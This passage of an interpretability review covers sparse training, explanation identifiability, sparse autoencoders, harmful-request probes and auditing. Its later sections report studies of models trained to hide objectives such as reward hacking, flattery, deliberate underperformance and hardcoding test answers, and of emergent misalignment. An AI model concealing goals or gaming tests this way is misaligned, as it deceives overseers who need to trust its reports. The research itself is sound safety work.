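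They also acknowledge that using few parts is only a stand-in for their goal, a short description of the whole computation. They have no general measure of how simple a part's computation is.

By September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai had tried parameter decomposition on a much larger model, Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. In *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), they tied each part of the weights to the features it reads or writes. They trained the parts to reproduce the internal results of the matrix under study, which is easier to scale up than testing the output of the whole model.

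### Training networks that have shorter explanations

Explanations of an ordinary network's weights tend to be long because almost everything is connected to everything else. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to avoid this problem by training transformers with very few connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

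In one study, researchers trained sparse models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still did the task well with every other component fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with similar overall performance.

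The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another has a positive activation for double marks and a negative one for single marks. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a high average indicates that one list is inside another. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would omit the second closing bracket in long lists. Both the model and dense models of similar ability made this error. The short explanation therefore predicted errors that the researchers had not used to find it.

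Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of the same ability. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the model worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. They have begun to train sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. In an early test, changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translating that change into the dense model made the dense model much more likely to choose the other mark.

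*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, using three tasks in ordinary English. It also found that searching for small circuits can produce misleading ones. In one nonsense task, the model had to write "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 components did this with over 95% accuracy, although the original model had no reason to have learned it. A sensible version of the task needed about 10 components.

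In another test, the model had to choose a pronoun for the first of two people, as in "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The author searched for circuits using only pairs of opposite gender, so a circuit could succeed either by using the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The original model was usually right on same-gender pairs too, so it can't have relied only on the second name. Yet many of the searches found a circuit that relied only on the second name and failed on same-gender pairs.

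These results are evidence against the search procedure, not against sparse training. The author also set the removed components to zero instead of to their average values, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. Even so, a small circuit's high accuracy on its task is weak evidence that the original model uses that circuit.

Later work on sparse models is encouraging but small in scale. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can individually explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights, far more than in dense models. The models in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) have five layers and were trained on children's stories. Barez and colleagues still list compute requirements and the limit of tens of millions of nonzero weights as unsolved problems.

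### Facts and procedures in large models

The best short explanations so far describe procedures, such as finding the largest number, modular addition or closing a quoted string. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a reason to expect this: an explanation can compress observations only if they contain regularities, and a purely random series has none.

Much of the information a language model stores, like the facts needed to recognise objects, follows from no general rule. For example, specifying the capital of each of 195 countries from a list of 195 takes about 7.6 bits per country, or roughly 1,500 bits in total. A shorter description would have to leave out some capitals or include wrong ones. By contrast, a table of all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers below 100 would take about 76,000 bits, but a few lines of code can generate every entry.

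Even when a task has a short rule, the network may not use it. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by combining many overlapping heuristics, and no one has fully explained ARC's 432-weight AlgZoo network, although its task can be stated in one sentence. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

None of these experiments separates facts from procedures in a large model, so it is unclear how much of such a model's performance a short explanation could capture. But an explanation can treat the two separately. For example, a short account of how a model looks up a capital could apply to every country, with the capitals themselves listed in a long table that nobody needs to memorise.

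## Whether a network has one correct higher-level description

Researchers usually report one explanation of a behaviour along with the tests it passed. Passing a test is good evidence for an explanation only if rival explanations would have failed it. If two incompatible explanations both pass, we don't know which mechanism the network uses or which parts to change to alter the behaviour.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how often a network's behaviour has incompatible explanations. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data allow only one setting of its parameters, and they asked whether explanations of networks are identifiable too. They count two explanations as incompatible if both cover the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but differ in the algorithm or in which parts of the network carry it out.

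### Thousands of explanations for six neurons

Their main example is a network with two inputs and two layers of three neurons. It computes XOR, outputting 1 if exactly one input is 1. The network is small enough for a computer to go through all of its circuits.

Some researchers find a circuit first and then interpret its parts. Méloux and colleagues followed this approach by testing every possible sub-network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the neurons' activations. The circuits had an average of about 536 such labelings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

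Other researchers start with an algorithm and look for it in the network, as in causal abstraction. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR and tested two algorithms on this network. They found 159 ways to map the two algorithms onto the neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

A hand-built network shows how one neuron can have two labels. Its first neuron computes $n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+y)$, its second computes $n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2-x-y)$, and its output is $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(n_1-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2-1)$.

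| Inputs | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | Output | OR reading: at least one on? / not both on? | AND reading: both on? / neither on? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / yes |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes / yes | no / no |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | yes / no | yes / no |

The OR and AND readings both fit every row, and they differ only in whether an activation of 1 counts as high or low. The network outputs 1 when both answers are yes under the OR reading, and when both are no under the AND reading.

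We can tell the two readings apart by copying the value of $n_1$ from one run into another. If we run the network on 0, 0 and copy in $n_1$ from the input 0, 1, then $n_1$ is 1, $n_2$ is still 2, and the output is 0. The OR reading predicts 1, because both answers are now yes, while the AND reading correctly predicts 0. Five other swaps change $n_1$. The AND reading predicts the output correctly for all five if we count a negative output as 0, while the OR reading is wrong for all five.

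More than one explanation can pass the swap test, as the 159 mappings show. When Méloux and colleagues widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first approach. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

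These counts overstate how much the explanations disagree. XOR has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. The search can count a circuit and a slightly larger version of it separately. Two circuits in different places may also both be real, if the network computes the answer twice. Still, Méloux and colleagues found many explanations using the field's ordinary criteria, without the elaborate maps behind the non-linear representation dilemma, and preferring the simplest did not narrow them to one. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, so the size of the problem there is unknown.

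### Features that change and regions that recur

Researchers who explain a network in terms of features face the same question. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether sparse autoencoders find a canonical set of features, meaning a unique and complete set whose features can't be split further. They compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for GPT-2 small.

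Adding features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one tests whether the smaller one is complete. Some of the added features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. In one dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size. One of these was a feature for the phrase "make sure".

Researchers tested whether features can be split by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the features in a large dictionary. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, German things and words that start with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of such pieces, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the pieces accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so they aren't a canonical set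 either.

Larger dictionaries contain such compounds because of the penalty on active features. For example, a dictionary of three colours and three shapes needs two features to describe a blue square, while a dictionary of all nine combinations needs one. Both descriptions are accurate, and Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose the size that suits their task.

Even dictionaries of the same size can differ. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the initial weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if its cosine similarity to some feature in that run was at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

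The unstable features matter less than the stable ones. They are active less than half as often, and many respond to word fragments or punctuation. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. More training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

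Individual unstable features rarely reappear across runs, but together they occupy much the same region of activation space in every run. A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. The point (3, 4) is 3 steps along one axis and 4 along the other. If we rotate the axes so that one points along (0.6, 0.8), the same point is 5 steps along that axis and 0 along the other. Both descriptions are exact, and two runs whose features lay along these different pairs of axes would share no features, but their features would span the same plane.

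Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features directions of their own and squeezed another 20 into a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowding can cause instability, though they don't claim that it explains every unstable feature in GPT-2. The shared region in GPT-2 is also much less confined than a plane, with an effective dimension about 60% of that of the whole space, so knowing the region doesn't narrow down the features' possible directions very much.

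### Algorithms that outlast their components

A description in terms of algorithms may be more stable than one in terms of features. In 2024, Merullo and colleagues found that the small and medium versions of GPT-2 use the same circuit to complete sentences like the one about Priya and Tom. Tigges and colleagues found a consistent algorithm for this task in Pythia models of very different sizes, although the larger models used more components. This stability had limits, though, because the Pythia circuit differed from the GPT-2 circuit.

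Both groups had to work out the mechanisms before they could compare them. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva propose a way to decide whether two networks share an interpretation without having to write the interpretation down. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

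To compare networks A and B, they first make variants of each by altering components outside its circuit for the task. These changes shouldn't affect the algorithm. They then take two variants of A and one of B, and check whether the activations of the first variant of A are closer to those of the second or to those of B's variant. Two networks are close if a linear transformation can turn the activations of one into those of the other with little error. They repeat this with the roles of A and B reversed. If $p$ is the share of comparisons in which variants of the same network are closer, the score is

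$$1 - |2p - 1|.$$

If A and B use different algorithms, variants of the same network should nearly always be closer, so $p$ is near 1 and the score is near 0. If they use the same algorithm, either result of the comparison is about equally likely, so $p$ is near ½ and the score is near 1.

Sun and Toneva first tried the method on six transformers they had written by hand, so they knew each one's algorithm. All six check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by counting its entries. The sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average when compared with one another and 0.01 when compared with the counting algorithms. The method therefore detects degrees of similarity as well as exact matches.

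On the name task, the average score was 0.13 between models from different families (GPT-2 and Pythia), but 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other. Sun and Toneva conclude that researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million weights and apply what they learn to one with 2.8 billion. The evidence for this is weaker than in the experiment with lists, because models in the same family share training data and design, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. The method also requires researchers to know which components belong to the circuit, which Sun and Toneva took from the 2024 studies.

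Whether two networks share an interpretation also depends on how detailed the interpretation is. All networks that produce the right name share an interpretation that describes only that behaviour, but hardly any two networks share one that specifies every weight. Researchers who claim a match therefore have to state the level of detail.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition is the best-studied case of networks that may solve one task in different ways. Nanda and colleagues found an algorithm, now known as the Clock, that adds angles on a circle by multiplying coordinates. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported that similar networks use a different method, which they named the Pizza.

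The Pizza algorithm averages the two numbers' positions on a circle instead of multiplying. To add 3 and 5 modulo 7, it averages (−0.90, 0.43) and (−0.22, −0.97) to get (−0.56, −0.27). This point lies inside the circle, in the direction of four sevenths of a turn, which is half of 3 + 5. Doubling the angle gives eight sevenths, the same direction as one seventh, so the answer is 1. The network can double the angle using absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily. Yip and colleagues later worked out how the neurons do this in a trained network.

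For numbers $a$ and $b$, a possible answer $c$, a modulus $p$ and a frequency $k$, the Pizza algorithm's score is

$$\left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right|\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}.$$

The Clock's score is the same without the first factor, which is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The two algorithms therefore differ in how strongly they favour the right answer:

| Sum modulo 7, with $k = 1$ | Clock's score for the answer 1 | Pizza's score for the answer 1 |
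| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 + 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

The Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so a network using only that circle can't distinguish the two sums. Zhong and colleagues found that the network compensates by using several frequencies. One of their networks got 32.8% of sums right with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

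Zhong and colleagues measured how far a network's score for the right answer depends on the difference between the two numbers, on a scale from 0 (entirely) to 1 (not at all). The value was 0.17 for a transformer with constant attention, which draws equally on both numbers whatever they are, and 0.85 for an ordinary transformer. As they increased the share of ordinary attention in the mix, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged numbers in circles, so there are other solutions that nobody has fully described.

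### Are they really two algorithms?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the distinction in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded the two main networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the inputs to the networks' MLP neurons. If the ordinary transformer used the Clock algorithm, these inputs should trace a circle, with one point for each possible sum. In both networks, the inputs to the groups of neurons they plotted instead filled a disc, as expected if a network adds the two positions together. After finding the same pattern in hundreds of other networks, they concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

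*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that both kinds of network use the same, more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, if a number below 15 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. In the networks, each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and only the right answer is in every group's set. In a Pizza network with modulus 59, for example, one group favours answers about four apart.

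This abstract description is compatible with both Clock and Pizza, because it leaves out how a group of neurons arrives at its set of answers. But the two groups of researchers also disagree about whether one particular network multiplies, and they can't both be right. An experiment could help settle this. Suppose we add a small vector to the position of $a$ and subtract the same vector from the position of $b$. The midpoint doesn't change, so a network that uses only the midpoint must give the same output, while one that multiplies will usually give a different output.

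In a closely related measurement, Zhong and colleagues had already compared how the output responds to a tiny change in either number's position. The two responses were 99% similar in the Pizza network but only 33% similar in the disputed network, so the disputed network doesn't rely on the midpoint alone. The disc that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found may be just as real, because it describes activations on ordinary inputs, while the tiny changes produce positions the network never normally receives. The difference between the responses could also arise because attention depends on the positions, even if the network doesn't use the Clock's formula.

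*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) provides further evidence that networks differ. On the scale that Zhong and colleagues used, all of its networks scored between 0.976 and 0.990, even further from Pizza than the disputed network. It also gives a reason not to choose an algorithm by how much of the output it accounts for, because Clock-style waves account for 81% of the variation even in a pure Pizza pattern. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in their Pizza network, their Clock formula accounted for about 75% of the output. That is about what a Pizza network should produce, so it isn't partial support for the Clock.

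### When several descriptions can be right

Pluralists hold that one phenomenon can have several good explanations, because people ask different questions about it and leave out different details. Hu and colleagues apply this idea to networks. They treat the choice of what to describe, such as neurons, features, circuits or whole populations, as a hypothesis that evidence can overturn. The behaviour limits the choice, because an explanation has to capture the organisation the behaviour depends on.

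Evidence from neighbouring levels also limits which higher-level descriptions of a network can be correct. If a neuron seems to represent something, researchers can check whether other neurons still carry the information without it. In the prefrontal cortex they do, even after researchers exclude all the neurons that respond selectively. Researchers can also check whether a few neurons are enough to explain a behaviour that seems to depend on a pattern across many. If a higher-level account predicts an effect that the lower-level account rules out, at least one of them is wrong.

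Several descriptions of one network can all be correct if they differ in their level of detail and make compatible predictions. The Clock and the remainder algorithm can both be true of one network, just as "it strikes out the repeated name" and a list of attention heads can both be true of GPT-2. Descriptions that no experiment could distinguish can also all be correct. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which use different basic quantities but predict the same motions.

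The OR and AND readings of the hand-built network conflict, so they are not complementary. They assign different meanings to the same neurons and predict different results for the same swaps, and one of them is wrong every time. When a pluralist accepts several accounts, the simplest way to check whether they conflict is to find an intervention for which they predict different results, then carry it out.

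Stability is a less reliable guide, because a description can be stable just by being vague. Hu and colleagues recommend looking for what stays the same across models and training runs, since a detail that changes every time probably belongs to the implementation. But "it computes the sum" is true of every network that adds correctly, including Clock and Pizza networks, and doesn't explain how they do it.

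When two circuits can each produce a behaviour, an experiment on mice suggests what to try. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its motor cortex show activity that predicts the movement. Hu and colleagues describe how researchers briefly silenced one side and saw its activity quickly recover. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the wait was over. Either side could evidently maintain the activity and restore it in the other. Researchers can treat two candidate circuits in a network in the same way:

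| What we disable | Network uses only circuit 1 | Either circuit is enough | Network needs both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit 1 | Behaviour fails | Behaviour continues | Behaviour fails |
| Circuit 2 | Behaviour continues | Behaviour continues | Behaviour fails |
| Both | Behaviour fails | Behaviour fails | Behaviour fails |

Méloux and colleagues didn't run this test in their search for circuits. They kept one circuit and removed everything else, which shows that the circuit can compute XOR by itself but not that the full network relies on it. The test isn't conclusive, though. Circuits often share components, so researchers would have to disable only the parts that differ, and later components may compensate for the loss. Researchers can also rule out only the circuits they have thought of. A computer could list every circuit in the six-neuron network, but not in a language model.

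## Whether knowing the lower level improves prediction and control

An accurate description of a network's parts may have no practical use. Researchers test whether these descriptions help with tasks such as spotting harmful requests, changing what a model writes about, or finding a fault deliberately hidden in it.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test gives every method the same task and data. It also includes the best available method that doesn't rely on an account of the network's parts, because a weak baseline can make a method look more useful than it is. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes how researchers were "initially tricked by promising results" for sparse autoencoders. The advantage disappeared each time they looked hard for a stronger baseline.

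The conditions should also differ from those in which researchers built the explanation, so that no method can succeed just by relying on accidental patterns in familiar examples.

Having access to a network's activations is also different from being able to explain them. Training a linear probe on activations requires labelled examples, but no knowledge of what any neuron or feature does. If a probe outperforms a sparse autoencoder, access to the activations may have helped even though splitting them into features did not.

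### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one of the results that led their team to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They wanted to detect harmful requests to a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights, even when the prompt contained a jailbreak, which is text designed to get round a model's refusals.

The 4,046 training examples combined harmful and harmless requests from two public collections. The researchers added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. They also put harmful-looking text in harmless prompts, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The 3,850 unfamiliar test prompts came from other collections and used different jailbreaks and harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

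Smith and colleagues expected the autoencoder to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns than one that uses every activation. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5.

The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones, where it put about one pair in 1,000 in the wrong order. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 features fit them and did well on new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

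Another comparison suggests why. A linear probe trained on the original autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.002 lower on familiar test prompts, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, than a probe trained on the activations themselves. The reconstruction had evidently lost information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

Smith and colleagues are unsure how far to generalise from one task. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would do badly. The autoencoder may also have missed some of the relevant concepts, or represented the accidental patterns just as clearly as the real ones.

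The autoencoder did help the researchers find a flaw in their data, though the scores don't reflect this. One of its best features for telling the two collections apart responded to question marks, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers removed this difference before training, so the linear probe also benefited from the discovery. But Kantamneni and colleagues report in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods find such flaws about as well. They also found no consistent improvement from adding autoencoder probes to a set of ordinary ones.

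A near-perfect AUROC doesn't make a linear probe ready for use either. AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, while a monitor also needs a threshold. Suppose harmless prompts score between 1 and 2 and harmful ones between 5 and 6, so we set the threshold at 3.5. If every score is 3 points higher on a new set of prompts, the ranking is still perfect, but the monitor flags every harmless prompt.

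*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes kept roughly the same AUROC when researchers moved them from a base model to two models derived from it, although the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. But thresholds did not carry over from one dataset to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

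Both methods work less well on new combinations of concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) gives a toy example in which the training data contains concepts 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. When 1 and 3 then appeared together, even autoencoders trained with the right answers failed to recover them. Sparse coding, which runs a new search for the best few features on every input, recovered them. At least in this example, a description in terms of features was still possible, and the failure came from how the autoencoders computed the features.

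### Steering a model towards a chosen topic

A direction that detects a concept well may be poor at controlling it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared how well different methods detect concepts and steer models towards them, using 500 concepts and two Gemma 2 models. In the steering test, each method had to make a model include a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in its answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently.

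The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5 overall, and one with 2, 2 and 0 scores 0.

The alternatives included prompting, in which a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a small set of examples.

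| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with small additions to the weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| A direction trained for both jobs (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
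| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not applicable |

The linear probe was among the best methods at detection but one of the worst at steering. Using labelled examples to choose autoencoder features made detection much better but did not improve steering. The detection task also looks fairly easy, since a program that counts words and never examines the model scored 0.914.

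Wu and colleagues took the 500 concepts from the autoencoders' own lists of features. This may not have given the autoencoders much of an advantage, because a language model wrote the labels from the text that activates each feature, and Wu and colleagues accept that many labels were shallow or poor.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) explains why such labels can mislead. Some features mainly respond to words in the input, while others mainly influence what the model writes next. One feature responded to the word "primary". When the researchers amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". Another feature promotes the word "hair", and amplifying it by the right amount produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

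Arad and colleagues therefore amplify each feature once on a neutral prompt and keep it only if the expected words become more likely. The scores below are for the larger Gemma model, with steering at two layers.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Autoencoder, in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder, in Arad and colleagues' setup, without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
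| Autoencoder, with the strictest selection | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Selecting features by their effects helps, though part of the improvement on AxBench was present before any selection. The comparison with prompting and LoRA also seems to favour the autoencoder, because the strict selection drops the concepts whose features failed, while the other two methods are scored on the full benchmark.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, improved the labels instead. They matched features to tags people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and tuned the steering strength for each feature. The best results came close to LoRA but remained below prompting, which also improved with the simpler labels. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that developers train these models to follow prompts, whereas steering is "controlled damage".

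*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found that steering works better when features are selected by how much they change the model's confidence in the next token. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best ones for producing it. All this work makes autoencoders better at steering, but prompting is still the better way to get a model to do something simple, such as mention baseball.

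### Finding a hidden behaviour

In both of these tests, the researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. *Position* (2025) argues that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts that nobody has thought of, and that failures on known concepts needn't count against this use. However, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in artificial data where those features were known. Such a low recovery rate would prevent a complete inventory of a model's features, but it matters less to an investigator who needs only one good clue.

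Auditing experiments test whether investigators can discover a model's hidden objective. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking, in which a model seeks high scores in ways its developers don't want, and to conceal that objective. They asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate the model. Three teams found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

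This result alone doesn't show that knowledge of the model's internals made the difference. The same experiment introduced a method that needs no access to activations, in which an investigator has the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. The model may then reveal things it has learned to hide in its own answers. Four teams are also too few to measure what each tool contributed, and people who know the answer can't repeat the search. There is some evidence that such knowledge helps. In a separate game about models that deliberately underperform on tests, investigators who saw only inputs and outputs could not identify the models.

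Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an automated investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, which they could run as often as they liked. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

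The investigator always had ordinary chat access and, in most conditions, one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if another language model judged one of the guesses to be right.

| Extra tool | Needs activations? | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
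| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of the answer, with many generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The benefit of internal tools depended on how the model had been trained. On models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, the five tools raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone.

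One case shows why internal tools should be compared with strong alternatives. Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. For the version trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, the investigator found this behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 15 runs by having the model continue raw text, and also in 15 by forcing the start of the model's answer.

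The text-continuation tool probably works by indirectly revealing the training data. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may write something similar when it continues raw text. The tool's success rate was 86.6% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, and its gains were much smaller on models trained through conversations. Both this tool and the internal ones are more valuable to outside auditors, who usually can't read the training documents, than to developers who can.

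An investigator can also have good evidence and still guess wrong. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that contained the expected test answers. The autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Steering towards honesty often made models claim faults they did not have, which misled the investigator.

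A more skilled investigator might use the same clues better, so these numbers measure the tools as used by one particular model. The hidden behaviours also came from narrow extra training, which tends to leave clear traces in a model's activations. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and others in which an automated investigator that compared activations before and after such training inferred its subject significantly more accurately than investigators relying on prompting. A fault that developed gradually during ordinary training might be much harder to find.

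### When one bad habit spreads

Comparing activations before and after training also produced one of the best examples of an internal explanation that can be used to predict and control behaviour. Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment, where "emergent" means only that the broad effect was unexpected.

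In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and showed that training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also produces it. When asked for ways to make money quickly, GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

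Wang and colleagues measured broad misalignment with 44 prompts, counting only malicious, illegal or unethical answers as misaligned. It also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and in the reasoning model o3-mini when they trained it by rewarding bad answers instead of showing it examples. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than a written answer. They therefore suspected that broad misalignment was easy to trigger because the models already represented something like it.

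To find this representation, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from before the fine-tuning. For each feature $i$, they calculated how much its average activation on the 44 prompts had risen:

$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}\big[f_i^{\text{after}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f_i^{\text{before}}\big].$$

A large increase shows only that a feature accompanies the new behaviour, so the researchers tested the 1,000 features with the largest increases by adding each one's direction to the original model's activations. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent. Subtracting the same directions from the misaligned models' activations made those models less misaligned.

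The strongest of the ten features, called the toxic persona feature, was active in every misaligned model examined. Some selection was inevitable, because anyone who tries 1,000 directions will find a few that disturb a model in the desired way. But subtracting a direction that merely disturbs a model would be unlikely to make several different misaligned models behave better.

Several of the paper's findings did not depend on looking inside the model:

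| Finding | Did it need the model's activations? |
| --- | --- |
| Narrow bad advice causes broad misalignment | No, the answers show it |
| Misaligned reasoning models sometimes describe themselves as a "bad boy" or similar character | No, their written reasoning shows it |
| One feature distinguishes the misaligned models from the others | Yes |
| The feature sometimes rises before the ordinary tests detect any misalignment | Yes |
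| Subtracting the feature suppresses misalignment | Yes |
| Further training on 200 good examples removes the misalignment caused by insecure code | No |

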